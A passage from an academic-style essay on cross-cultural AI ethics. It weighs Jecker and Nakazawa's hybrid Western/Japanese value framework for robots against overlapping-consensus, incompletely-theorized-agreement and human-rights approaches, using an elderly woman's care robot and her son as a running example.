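| Dignity | Aspirational | Gain support for a basic level of human capabilities |
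| Solidarity | Aspirational | Gain a good society whose valued relationships include robots |

Jecker and Nakazawa ask drafters to balance caution and optimism against each other. For example, a ministry that wants to give a talking robot to every pensioner who lives alone would have to consider what happens if the maker leaks the recordings, while a ministry that wants to forbid such robots would have to consider how many people would then have no one to talk to. Jecker and Nakazawa admit that combining the values can create tensions, but they do not explain how much one value should count against another. This is difficult to decide because privacy and solidarity have no common unit of measurement.

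### Trust and solidarity

Trust and solidarity are the most unusual items on the list because Jecker and Nakazawa define both as relationships that include robots. They illustrate trust with the Moonshot goal of robots that people feel comfortable with, and with the Japanese taste for *kawaii* (cute, childlike) things. A cute robot also avoids the "uncanny valley", the unease people are said to feel at a machine that looks almost human. They illustrate solidarity with robots that fit into families and natural environments.

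The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed use "trust" and "solidarity" differently from Jecker and Nakazawa. Trust there mostly means trustworthy technology and developers, or customers' confidence, and one guideline warns against trusting AI too much. Solidarity mostly concerns jobs lost to AI, a strong social safety net and a fair division of the gains, so the six documents that mention it cannot be counted as support for robots in the family. Jecker and Nakazawa present their list as giving more room to values that existing guidance neglects, but their versions of trust and solidarity are closer to new values under old names. Drafters are free to redefine the words this way, as long as delegations voting for "solidarity" understand that it does not mean support such as unemployment benefit.

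Their version of trust has another weakness, which a talking doll for older people illustrates. The South Korean company Hyodol makes the soft, pigtailed doll, and The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reports that about 14,500 are in use in the country. When its owner comes home, the doll tells her that it has waited all day and asks to come along next time. She may feel entirely comfortable with it while knowing nothing about where her recordings go. International principles should require that a robot deserve trust, but they can leave its appearance to the manufacturer.

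### What the robot should tell her son

Owners of Hyodol companion dolls in South Korea decide in advance whether welfare workers may see certain recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain. The company says it uses voice recordings only internally, to train the doll's chatbot. The dolls also notify relatives when their sensors detect an emergency, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025).

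Suppose the older woman in the running example has refused all such sharing. Her robot hears her crying most evenings, and its records show that she has not eaten a meal in three days. Her son, who lives in another city, asks the care service whether she is all right.

Privacy favours telling him nothing, but solidarity, as Jecker and Nakazawa define it, favours telling him, since a member of the household who noticed these things would probably call him. Beneficence also favours telling him, autonomy favours respecting her refusal, and dignity could support either answer. The list contains no rule for choosing among these values. Most other guidelines have the same gap, and Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should take priority or how to resolve conflicts between them.

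Whether the two values conflict depends on what people mean by them. Some of the experts whom Oguine and colleagues interviewed described privacy as something a family holds jointly. On that view, the son already shares in the family's privacy, so telling him does not breach it. Solidarity can also be a reason to record less. One guideline in the review by Jobin and colleagues warns that collecting data about individuals may undermine solidarity and encourage "radical individualism".

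*Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, an analysis of a home-care robot called ROB-IN, considers privacy in relation to autonomy and well-being rather than as an absolute value. That seems right, but officials would still have to decide how much disclosure a given gain in well-being justifies.

### Three ways to set priorities

Drafters could supply the missing rule by ranking the values in a fixed order. A lower value would then matter only when the higher ones gave no reason either way. If privacy ranked above solidarity and every other value that favours telling the son, the care service would tell him nothing, even about the missed meals.

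A complete ranking of eleven values has to order 55 pairs. Placing the whole precautionary group above the aspirational group settles 30 of them and leaves 25 within the groups. But almost every talking robot carries some risk to privacy, so the aspirational values would hardly ever affect decisions, and the hybrid would in practice be a precautionary framework with more values listed.

Engineers can easily apply a fixed ranking of values, but it is hard for governments to agree to one. Heath reports that a national textbook on engineering ethics in China puts the group before the individual, obligation before rights and responsibility before freedom. If an international ranking put the individual first, a government that accepted the textbook's ranking would lose every dispute between the individual and the group. If the international ranking put the group first, governments that prioritize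 individual rights would lose all of those disputes.

A less demanding approach is to set a threshold, so that caution governs severe or irreversible harm and expected benefit governs everything else. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation has a narrower rule of this kind, which reserves irreversible and life-and-death decisions for people. Three days without food could endanger the woman's life, so caution would apply and would be a reason to tell somebody. Her crying in the evenings would probably fall below the threshold, so officials would ask whether telling her son would do her more good than harm, given that she might stop confiding in the robot.

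The "or" in "severe or irreversible" makes the condition too broad. The son cannot forget what he has heard, so every disclosure is irreversible, and caution would be required even for a remark about her dinner. Drafters would do better to require severity and treat irreversibility as one factor that makes a harm more severe.

Societies would still disagree about which harms are severe. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* points out that using images to detect falls or monitor bathroom use may help keep someone alive but also infringe their dignity. If the text counts only bodily danger as severe, a society that regards being seen undressed as a grave humiliation has to accept the camera whenever officials expect it to do enough good. Slow harms are also easy to miss. A nurse quoted by The Star worries that relatives may visit less if they feel that a device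 is caring for their parents. No single missed visit is severe, so the main worry of a society that values family closeness above most things might never reach the threshold. Officials could partly correct this by adding up the missed visits over a year.

A third solution applies different values to different fields, perhaps caution to medicine and policing, and partnership to companionship and play. But one robot can belong to several fields. Hyodol's doll, for example, reminds its owner to take her medicine and sings to her when she is bored. A regulator could apply medical standards only to the reminders, but both functions use the same microphone.

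Countries may also want the same machine for different jobs. In *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots*, Ide, Suwa and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 858 older people, family carers and care professionals in Japan, Ireland and Finland. Some factors predicted willingness to use a robot in only one country. In Japan they included help with moving around, in Ireland alerts to relatives and staff, and in Finland the robot's design. The Irish and Finnish samples had fewer than 200 people each, so the results can't be taken as nationally representative. But if Irish officials saw the robot as a health monitor and Japanese officials saw it as a walking aid, a single international list of fields would suit one of them badly. A society that regards care for a parent as a family matter might also resent medical rules being applied at home.

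The threshold is the best of the three for an international text because a government with unusual priorities has to give way only on severe harms and can otherwise rank the values as it likes. For other conflicts, UNESCO's Recommendation calls for assessing the context while respecting proportionality and human rights. This would rule out some responses to the son, such as publishing the records to shame him into visiting, but it does not settle what to tell him.

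### What the aspirational values add

Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines concentrate on preserving privacy, dignity and autonomy in spite of AI, and largely neglect whether AI could promote them. That gap is the best reason to want a hybrid framework, and it has little to do with Japan. A purely protective reading of autonomy requires that a robot not manipulate the older woman it assists. Under an aspirational reading, it also matters whether the robot could help her get to choir practice. Officials who decide what to buy with public money need to consider both.

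A hybrid framework can also correct principles that list only dangers or only benefits. The nurse who worries about family visits had recommended Hyodol's doll to a 78-year-old patient, and told The Star that she had seen it significantly ease depression among older people who live alone. A hybrid would give officials reason to consider the relief she observed and also to count visits. Her impression is weaker evidence than a trial, but South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and nobody found them for an extended period, so withholding such devices may also do harm.

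In *Incorporating Cultural Values Into Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Principles*, Nguyen and Nguyen adopt the same combination and describe the European and Japanese approaches as complementary. They add the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, as an example of Western caution in law. But they take most of their account of the two robot cultures from Jecker and Nakazawa, so their agreement is not independent support.

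### Can Japan stand for the East?

A framework that claims to be more international because it adds one country's outlook is open to the objection that neighbouring countries may see AI differently. Official guidelines in South Korea and China tend to treat AI as a tool, and half of the list would have been much less optimistic if it had come from an Asian text based on them.

Nguyen and Nguyen run into this problem when they discuss "Asian values". Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister until 1990, argued that Asian societies shared a preference for harmony, community and respect for authority, and the economist Amartya Sen disputed this. Nguyen and Nguyen concede that some of these values may be imaginary but still treat Japan as representative of Asia. None of the values Lee listed implies affection for robots. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*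 cites a survey of Israeli Jews in which strongly collectivist people were more negative about robots in elder care than strongly individualistic people.

Even Japan fits the stereotype poorly. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the advice that AI models give to users in different countries with data from the World Values Survey. The models treated Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented, while the survey showed a modernising and increasingly secular society. Drafters who rely on English-language accounts of Japan could easily make the same mistake. Ide and colleagues doubt that Japanese culture predisposes people to like robots, and argue that government, industry and universities have worked to make the culture friendlier to robots.

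Jecker and Nakazawa can reply that their labels mean only that a view is widespread in a place. They could also drop the labels, since a robot that helps an older woman reach her choir is useful wherever the idea came from. This is a good defence of the six values, but it does not show that adding them makes guidance more international. Supporting that claim would require evidence from many more countries.

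Dignity and autonomy are an especially odd fit for the Japanese side because both are central to the human rights tradition that critics usually call Western. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in an article that Nguyen and Nguyen quote, describes economic, social and cultural rights as indispensable for dignity. UNESCO's Recommendation calls privacy essential to protecting dignity, autonomy and agency. It therefore treats privacy, which is in the precautionary group, as valuable partly because it protects dignity and autonomy, which are in the aspirational group.

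Jobin and colleagues found positive readings of these words in their mostly Western collection too, including a freedom to flourish and a right to form relationships with other human beings. This counts against a defense that someone could offer, that the distinctive part is reading dignity as support for people's capabilities and autonomy as the freedom to do what they choose. It would be more accurate to give each value a protective side and a promoting side, without dividing the list into Western and Japanese halves. Privacy, for example, protects the older woman from eavesdroppers and also gives her somewhere to speak freely.

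A longer list of principles can also hide disagreement. One government could cite beneficence and solidarity to justify handing out care robots, while another could ban them on grounds of privacy and non-maleficence.

Short lists have this problem too, as the Chinese and European readings of "privacy" showed. A longer list at least makes it easier to identify which value a government has sacrificed, provided the text requires governments to state it. The country that bans the robots would have to write that it accepted more loneliness in return for fewer recordings. Jecker and Nakazawa also cite a view that distrust between North America and East Asia over AI ethics comes mainly from misunderstanding. If so, spelling out more values should help, though it would help less with the son's question, because people can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about it.

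### Four combinations of caution and partnership

Someone can hold a precautionary view, a partnership view, both, or neither, because precaution is about how to act when nobody knows what will happen, while partnership is about what machines are or can be to people. The image of counterweights wrongly suggests that more partnership means less caution.

| | Machines as tools | Machines as possible partners |
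|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | South Korea's 2018 guidelines, which rank people above machines and make suppliers assess social harm | The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's guidelines, which let AI become a quasi-member of society but require researchers to keep it under control |
| **Optimistic** | Bill Gates's 2007 article "A Robot in Every Home" | Japan's Society 5.0 plan for robots as family members |

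People who are cautious about machines and see them as tools treat a care robot much like a lift or a hospital bed. They want safety tests, a clear owner and someone who is legally liable, and they see no reason to discuss friendship with the robot.

Gates rejected partnership with robots, though he was not especially cautious about them. According to Jecker and Nakazawa, he imagined in his article robots that clean floors, fold laundry, dispense medicine and monitor the home, but none that are friends. He was a Western optimist, so he does not fit the contrast between a fearful West and a hopeful East.

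Someone who holds both views might welcome the robot into the family and, for that reason, want stricter rules for it than for a washing machine, because families are often careful about whom they leave alone with an elderly relative. Pechawis, who thinks of machines as kin, is also wary of them.

In the remaining combination, people see robots as companions and expect things to go well. Jecker and Nakazawa find this "unbridled enthusiasm" in Japanese stories about robots, and it is the attitude that most needs to be balanced with caution.

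Local authorities in South Korea now give robotic companion dolls to older people, although national guidelines treat AI as a tool. Officials can evidently support the use of robots for companionship without first agreeing that robots are partners.

Attachment can even strengthen the case for caution. If the older woman grows fond of the robot, the benefit *B* in the earlier threshold for withdrawing it, *B* ÷ *H*, rises because she would miss it more. The harm *H* also rises, because the maker could exploit her more easily and she would suffer more if the maker went bankrupt. If both doubled, Country X's threshold would be 2 ÷ 8 instead of 1 ÷ 4, which is still 25 per cent.

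Drafters should therefore write separate clauses on evidence and harm and on robot companions. A state could then accept the first while reserving its position on the second, which is harder when the text combines caution and optimism in a single clause.

### Values that arise from exchange

Jecker and Nakazawa quote a warning against treating Western ethics as a "base" to which others add their values. Yet their own method comes close to doing this, since it starts from eleven headings that three researchers in Zurich drew from mostly Western documents. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* relays a related criticism by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong that making Western ethics the standard puts other traditions at a disadvantage, because they have to meet its criteria before they can join the discussion.

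Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, proposes that drafters develop shared values through exchange between cultures, or "co-genesis", rather than expect to collect them ready-made from each culture. Fairness, for example, might come to draw on Western ideas of distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity. Younas compares the result to a mosaic in which each tile keeps its own character.

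In the care robot case, a hybrid framework would take privacy from one group and solidarity from the other, then look for a rule to rank them. In a co-genesis process, delegations would instead begin with the woman and her son. They might arrive at a value that neither side brought, such as the principle that a robot may pass on only what she would have wanted a trusted friend to pass on. This principle differs from both individual consent and family ownership of information, and it would allow the robot to mention the missed meals but not the crying.

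Younas offers two kinds of evidence that such exchange is possible. One is a survey of traditions in which powerful new beings are not necessarily a catastrophe, though one of its examples, the Dajjal of Islamic belief, is not reassuring because he is a deceiver who leads people astray. The other is an interpretation of keywords from a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles, in which themes such as fairness, privacy and safety recur across countries. Younas attributes the similarity to dialogue because many frameworks refer to one another. But one-way borrowing would produce the same keywords, and Chinese scholars' frequent references to European guidelines suggest that some of the borrowing is one-way. To distinguish dialogue from one-way borrowing, researchers would need to find European texts that had changed in response to Chinese, African or Indigenous ones.

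The proposal is also hard to put into practice. Younas describes it as an orientation rather than a "single method or procedural template", but a committee needs to know who speaks, who writes the first draft and what happens when talks fail. The most usable part is the demand that people from different traditions help choose the vocabulary from the beginning instead of commenting on a finished list. Jecker and Nakazawa's eleven values could serve as an agenda for such a meeting, as long as delegates could redefine or remove them. If no new value emerged, delegates might still accept the same rule about the robot's records for different moral reasons, an outcome known as overlapping consensus.

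## Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

Governments can accept the same rule for different moral reasons without resolving their disagreement about values. The philosopher John Rawls and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both tried to explain how such agreements work. They had the citizens and judges of a single country in mind, so drafters of international principles have to apply their ideas with some care.

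### Rawls's overlapping consensus

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, starts from the premise that free people will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the purpose of life, and that a government could unite them behind one doctrine only by oppressing them. He calls this lasting disagreement the fact of pluralism. He therefore looks for principles of justice that cover only a society's main political, social and economic institutions, and builds them from ideas already familiar in democratic life, such as the freedom and equality of citizens.

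Citizens reason from their own doctrines to the shared principles. In Rawls's model case, three groups support the basic freedoms of a constitutional state. Religious believers support them because their faith teaches toleration. Followers of Kant do so because they value autonomy in all of life, and followers of Mill because they value individuality in the same way. The third group relies on no wider doctrine and thinks that political values normally outweigh any values that conflict with them.

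This is an overlapping consensus, and Rawls contrasts it with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each party keeps only while it benefits from doing so. To tell them apart, he asks whether a group would still support the principles if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test. Both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so they would have tolerated each other only until one side could win.

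Rawls's typical example of a *modus vivendi* is a treaty between two states with opposed aims, which raises a concern about applying his idea to diplomacy. Suppose a rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines costs a country's firms €10 million a year, but signing it gives them access to foreign markets worth €50 million. The government complies. If that access later becomes worth only €5 million, the government has a reason to stop. A government that thought it wrong to deceive people about machines would have a reason to bear the loss, but nobody could tell the two governments apart when they signed.

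Rawls also warns that agreement on principles is worthless unless people agree on how to weigh evidence and decide what the principles require. Two governments have this problem if they share a precautionary principle but set different thresholds of evidence and harm. Citizens of a democracy can rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. But Rawls assumes that they also share a tradition of democratic thought, which UNESCO's member states do not. He leaves relations between states for later work.

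### Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements

Judges have to decide cases quickly, alongside colleagues whose philosophies they may reject. Sunstein (1994) argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that they do this through incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a rule or the outcome of a case without agreeing on the theory behind it.

Such agreements can form at different levels of generality. At the most general level, people accept a principle but disagree about what it entails. Almost everyone believes murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. American legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and other officials then had to decide what those words meant. People can also accept a moderately general principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination, but disagree about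 why it is right and whether it permits affirmative action.

Sunstein is most interested in agreement on particular outcomes, supported by a modest reason. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and accept that it applies to a driver called Jones, without any theory of punishment.

His best example is the United States Sentencing Commission. Some people wanted its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members ranked them differently. Others wanted sentences based on deterrence, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission therefore based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past, and gave specific reasons where it departed from them.

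One advantage of agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons is that those who lose a case "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has declared their deepest beliefs mistaken. They can also change their minds later without abandoning a whole theory. But as Sunstein concedes, people can agree on a bad rule, and the commission may have carried old prejudices into its guidelines. Drafters who wrote AI principles by averaging current industry practice would run the same risk.

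Sunstein notes that Rawls is more interested in people who agree on abstractions despite disagreeing about particulars, while he is more interested in the reverse. In Rawls's overlapping consensus, everyone supports the shared principles on moral grounds, whereas a party to Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement may have no theory, or may find theoretical disputes annoying. An overlapping consensus is therefore harder to reach and should last longer.

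Most AI principles resemble the agreements on murder and "feasible" rules, in that delegations sign "AI should be fair" and put off the argument about what fairness means. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers abstract agreements crucial for making constitutions and concrete ones for living under them. An international body could also reach abstract agreements first and concrete ones later, but soft law has no courts to settle the particulars, as constitutions usually do.

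The method can also apply to disagreements that aren't cultural. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposes incompletely theorized agreements between people who worry about AI's near-term effects and people who worry about its long-term ones. The two groups might well support the same safety test while disagreeing about which danger matters most.

### One rule from three starting points

Delegations could have different reasons for supporting a rule that operators must tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Suppose the care service in the running example also has an AI system phone the older woman every evening in a human-sounding voice. Three invented delegates consider whether the service must tell her that the caller is a machine.

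The first begins with individual rights. The woman is entitled to decide what she reveals about herself and to whom. She can't do this if she thinks she is confiding in a nurse while a company records and analyses the call, so the service must tell her.

The second begins with Confucian ethics, in which people owe each other different things as parents, children, rulers or friends. Confucius taught that names should fit what they name, because people who are mistaken about who is who cannot treat each other properly. If the woman takes the machine for a nurse, she will offer it the gratitude and courtesy she owes a nurse, so the service must tell her that she is dealing with a machine.

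The third argument begins with Ubuntu, which holds that people become fully human through other people. The woman believes she is talking to a neighbour, so the calls feel like part of a shared life, but there is no person at the other end. She may phone her real neighbours less as a result. So again, the service must tell her that she is talking to an AI.

All three countries could pass Rawls's test, since none of their reasons depends on how powerful the other countries are. They could also leave out their reasons, as Sunstein would recommend, and record only the rule that nobody should deceive people about who they are talking to.

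A fourth delegate might distrust all these appeals to tradition. *A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures in human rights* examines work by Bell, Metz and others on harmony and relationships in Confucianism and Ubuntu, and argues that consequences justify human rights better than cultures do. The delegate could still support the rule because people who know they are talking to a machine may check its medical advice more carefully.

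The reasons matter again as soon as someone asks what else the rule requires.

| Question | Rights | Confucian ethics | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the woman switch off repeated reminders? | Yes, because she can waive her own right | Only if she still treats the machine as a machine | Only if she still sees enough of other people |
| Must the service also tell her son about the calls? | Only if he speaks to the machine himself | Yes, because he is responsible for her care | Yes, because her care concerns everyone close to her |

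Other Confucians or defenders of rights might fill in the table differently. But these three delegates agree about the first notice and disagree about almost everything after it, so an international text could require that notice and leave rules about reminders and relatives to national law. If the drafters tried to agree on the reasons first, they might not agree on any rule.

### How much of the disagreement is misunderstanding

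Delegations will not find such overlaps if they are wrong about what the others believe, and there is good evidence that they often are. China's 2017 plan for AI set the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center" of the world by 2030. Some English translations turned this into "the world's primary AI innovation center", which changed a goal of being among the leaders into one of being the sole leader. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then said that China would dominate the AI industries by 2030.

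At the end of the 2010s, China's social credit system was a collection of separate schemes, though Western commentators have described it as a single score for each of the country's 1.4 billion citizens. Most of the scores came from financial institutions, and many of the measures dealt with fraud or local corruption. Chinese observers, in turn, tend to treat the United States as representative of the West and overlook how much American privacy law differs from European law.

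Misunderstanding therefore probably contributes more to distrust than people think when they blame incompatible values. But correcting a mistake does not always remove the disagreement behind it. Chinese authorities had banned more than 100 apps for violating users' privacy by 2020, so it is wrong to say that China does not care about privacy. Those bans restrained companies, however, and are compatible with the full access that Chinese principles, as Fung and Etienne read them, leave to the state. Better translation would clarify this difference over state access but would not reduce it.

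Countries also do not need to agree on everything. They have the most reason to agree when one country's choices affect others. If two armies let AI systems choose how to respond to an attack, a minor incident could escalate before any human understood it, and neither army can prevent this alone. Products that one country makes and another uses also need some common rules. Countries have less reason to agree about healthcare, because patients and doctors in different cultures may weigh the same benefits and risks differently without harming anyone abroad.

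By this standard, how a foreign manufacturer stores the older woman's recordings is an international matter, but her own country can decide whether her son may hear them, unless he lives abroad.

Governments that disagree about values have also reached practical agreements before. During the Cold War, a community of arms control experts gave American and Soviet officials a shared understanding of the nuclear problem, which helped them cooperate. Neither side had to accept the other's view of property or freedom. But governments share a practical rule most easily when they give up nothing by it, and the states that have nuclear weapons stayed out of the later treaty banning them.

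### The Universal Declaration and its missing reasons

The best-known agreement reached without shared reasons is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. According to the philosopher V. Bradley Lewis, when someone asked the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain how people with such different beliefs had agreed on a list of rights, he replied that they could agree "provided no one asks us why".

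Maritain knew the disagreements well. In 1947 and 1948, UNESCO asked intellectuals, theologians and political leaders around the world for their views on human rights. Jacques Havet, who coordinated the project, wrote that the answers reflected "nearly all the world's national groups and nearly all ideological approaches", according to UNESCO's magazine, the *Courier*. UNESCO published many of the answers in 1949, with an introduction by Maritain.

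Historians later treated this survey as proof that a worldwide consensus had existed before the Declaration. For *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale went through the archives and concluded that the survey was much less than people had supposed. He also published responses that UNESCO had left out, along with polite refusals to take part. According to the book's introduction, he first became suspicious because a political theorist had based a large claim about the survey on one recent book, whose main source turned out to be UNESCO's own 1949 volume.

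The drafting is better evidence than the survey. Roth's *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik* describes how two philosophers, one Chinese and one Lebanese, shaped the Declaration. Chang helped make it religiously neutral, so a Catholic, a Confucian and an atheist could each give their own account of where rights come from. He also emphasised duties, which appear in Articles 1 and 29, while Malik stressed the individual. The Declaration includes both without explaining how they fit together.

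Chang also argued for mentioning human dignity in the Preamble. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* traces dignity to Western philosophy and Christianity and doubts that it can serve as a universal category for AI. Chang's support suggests that people can adopt a concept that originated in another tradition. However, both he and Malik had encountered the ideas of the American philosopher John Dewey as students, so they were hardly outsiders to Western thought. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote. The Declaration therefore shows that people can agree on rights without agreeing on their foundations, but not that everyone agreed on those rights.

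### From "Asian values" to a clause on culture

In the 1990s, some Asian governments challenged the universality of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by appealing to the "Asian values" that Lee Kuan Yew had defended. Critics replied that this argument suited the people in power. In spring 1993, Asian governments meeting in Bangkok accepted that human rights are universal, but asked others to consider them in light of each country's and region's circumstances, history, culture and religion.

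The World Conference on Human Rights met in Vienna that June and kept both ideas. In a single sentence, its declaration recognises the significance of those particularities and backgrounds and gives states a duty to protect all human rights, whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. Governments that wanted room for their traditions and the critics of those governments could each quote part of that sentence in support.

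The conference also reaffirmed a right to development, which poorer countries had long supported. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* that some Western states remain reluctant to treat it as legally binding. Each side got something it wanted from the Vienna compromise and could still dispute other parts of it.

Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), written during the dispute, suggests that the disagreement was narrower than it sounded. It adopts the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "thin" rights, which include freedom from arbitrary killing, slavery and genocide. Governments that violate these rights seldom admit it, and when they do, they seldom cite culture as a defense. Culture has more influence on "thick" rights, which lack universal agreement, but even there countries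 often disagree more about priorities than content.

The thin core covers genocide, but it leaves out privacy, fairness and transparency, which are the usual subjects of AI principles. Drafters who relied only on thin rights could forbid a government to use AI to select people for massacre, but they could not address the older woman's recordings.

Giving culture more weight can also harm people within a country. The legal scholar Cao opposes cultural exceptions to human rights because people often use "tradition" and "culture" to defend practices that deny women freedom and equality. A family's joint claim to an older woman's data could have this effect if only her male relatives exercised it.

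UNESCO's member states dealt with part of this problem in their 2005 declaration on bioethics. Under Article 12, governments should give due regard to cultural diversity and pluralism, but no one may invoke them to infringe or limit the scope of human dignity, human rights or the declaration's own principles. The article clearly puts rights before culture, whereas the Vienna sentence left their order of priority somewhat open. It was an obvious model when UNESCO turned to AI.

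Even so, Article 12 leaves a gap, because a government can use culture to interpret a right rather than to override it. If accused of using culture to override privacy, it can deny this by arguing that privacy in its society never included keeping secrets from the police.

### Can human rights be the common floor?

Chatham House, a British research institute, considers human rights an existing and flexible baseline that most AI governance has overlooked. Using it would save drafters from starting again, and nearly every government has already endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in some form.

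Pak-Hang Wong warns about bad actors who use local culture as an excuse, which is a reason to want universal standards. But in *Cultural Differences as Excuses* he argues that supporters of the human rights approach to AI have neglected culture, although human rights theorists have long recognised its importance. He thinks that without an account of what culture may and may not change, the approach is philosophically incomplete and may not transfer easily to non-Western countries.

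Both points seem right, and together they support something like Article 12. Drafters need to limit what culture can excuse while leaving some room for interpretation within that limit. But they cannot use Wong's argument to decide whether a particular government has reinterpreted a right or abandoned it.

In *AI & Global Governance*, Canca (2019) objects that a list of rights does not settle conflicts between them. Her example is AI that diagnoses disease. Accurate tools serve the right to life, but developers need patients' records to build them, which threatens privacy. If engineers can protect the records fully, there is no conflict, and almost any moral theory would give the same answer as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If they cannot, the Declaration supports both building the tools and keeping the records private.

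Suppose developers could finish a tool in one year using records that identify patients, or in three years using records that do not. If the tool would save 500 lives a year, waiting would mean 1,000 more deaths. The Declaration does not say how to weigh those deaths against the privacy of, say, two million patients. Canca would turn to moral theory. A utilitarian would try to reduce total harm, a Kantian would ask what patients must consent to, and a theorist of social justice would ask which groups gain and lose.

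Defenders of human rights can answer that lawyers also work out how the listed rights apply. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* criticises AI ethicists for debating fairness as if it were a new problem, when courts have already interpreted it in concrete cases. Kriebitz and colleagues mention German constitutional law, where artistic freedom can conflict with other people's rights and dignity. In 2007, for example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a ban on a novel because readers could recognise the author's former partner in it.

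This is a good answer to the charge that human rights lead to a dead end, but it works better within Germany than between Germany and China. Canca notes that when lawyers move from the Declaration to binding national law, they introduce interpretations that are not universal. Her own alternative has the same weakness, since delegations that disagree about privacy are unlikely to agree on Kantian ethics. Drafters can still use human rights to identify which interests a government must consider and justify overriding, but they still need to decide which interests take priority.

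### Are shared norms too thin?

Wong has a more general objection to agreeing on rules for different reasons. In *What Should We Share?* (2009), he argues that norms every culture can accept will be either "open", so that each culture gives them its own meaning, or "thin", with no substantial moral content.

Ess defends a kind of pluralism in which cultures may interpret a norm differently as long as their interpretations share some point of reference. If nobody says which interpretations are legitimate, cultures can use the same word to justify contradictory policies. Wong fears that this leads back to relativism.

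Wong sees a problem with fixing a norm and letting each culture justify it differently. This can work in particular cases, Wong grants. Hongladarom, for instance, justifies privacy on Buddhist grounds as a protection against greed for power and material gain. But every tradition contains differing views. Chinese culture includes Confucian, Daoist and Zen thought, and Confucianism has several schools, so the same culture could supply reasons both for and against a norm. Wong thinks that without some higher position from which to judge between these reasons, there may be no norm that everyone shares.

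This proves less than Wong suggests. Western philosophers have also argued against nearly every human right, yet Western governments have signed human rights treaties. An agreement requires each government to find sufficient reason to accept the norm, but its tradition can still include dissenters.

Wong then considers the philosopher Søraker's proposal to reach an overlapping consensus through pragmatic arguments, which depend as little as possible on anyone's philosophy. One could tell the Chinese government, for example, that heavy internet surveillance is bad for China, without mentioning a right to free speech. Wong replies that, on this approach, a government that ignored the advice would be incompetent but not morally wrong. He adds that pragmatic arguments usually assume that economic progress matters most, which is itself a value, and that powerful countries can use them to dominate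 weaker ones.

Søraker accepts that agreements may be fragile if they have too little moral content, but replies that a norm can be more robust when people support it from several philosophical positions, because it does not depend on any one of them. This is plausible if "robust" means that the norm is unlikely to lose all its support, but having different reasons also makes it more likely that at least one party leaves. Suppose each moral justification has a 20 per cent chance of losing its hold over the next generation. If three countries all rely on the same justification, there is a 20 per cent chance that all three lose their reason for the rule. If they rely on three independent justifications, the chance that all three lose their reason falls to 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, but the chance that at least one does rises from 20 per cent to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

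It is worth giving up shared reasons to get agreement on a rule about honest chatbots, because the rule still protects people in the countries that keep it even if others abandon it. A shared reason would matter more for a ban on a weapon that could start a war, since a single country's departure might make the whole ban fail.

A rule can also be specific even when people share few reasons for it. The first notice to the older woman rests on very little shared philosophy, yet an inspector could phone the service and check whether the machine identifies itself. "Respect human dignity" has more philosophy behind it but gives the inspector less guidance. Wong's objection is therefore serious for abstract principles but much weaker for the specific duties Sunstein has in mind.

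Wong would replace shared norms with shared values, such as human flourishing or people's capabilities, which could give critics a moral basis for condemning abuses. But Wong leaves open what the values are, and the disputes about care robots show how easily two governments can both appeal to flourishing yet reach opposite decisions.

### Dialogue, or a contract

Coeckelbergh hopes that countries can find common ground through continuing dialogue, without fixing it in advance. He draws on Capurro, who, following the religious thinker Raimon Panikkar, holds that no culture is complete and so each can learn from the others. He also draws on Dewey's view of ethics as an unending experiment. AI is new enough that nobody knows the best way to live with it, and several cultures trying different arrangements may discover more than a single culture could. Human rights would have a place in this dialogue,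 alongside other values.

Participants do not enter such a dialogue as equals. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that colonial history has disrupted the concepts some people would use in moral argument, which puts those people at a disadvantage in international forums. It recommends that regional perspectives shape global rules from the start. Coeckelbergh similarly proposes resources for countries in the Global South, so that they can take part in the ethical discussion rather than only buy the technology.

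He doubts that current politics will allow much of this. Dialogue requires openness and a willingness to be vulnerable, but nationalist governments insist on borders, security and control over their own data, and war can end dialogue entirely. American and European officials invoke human rights in their competition with China, and Chinese officials respond by appealing to social stability.

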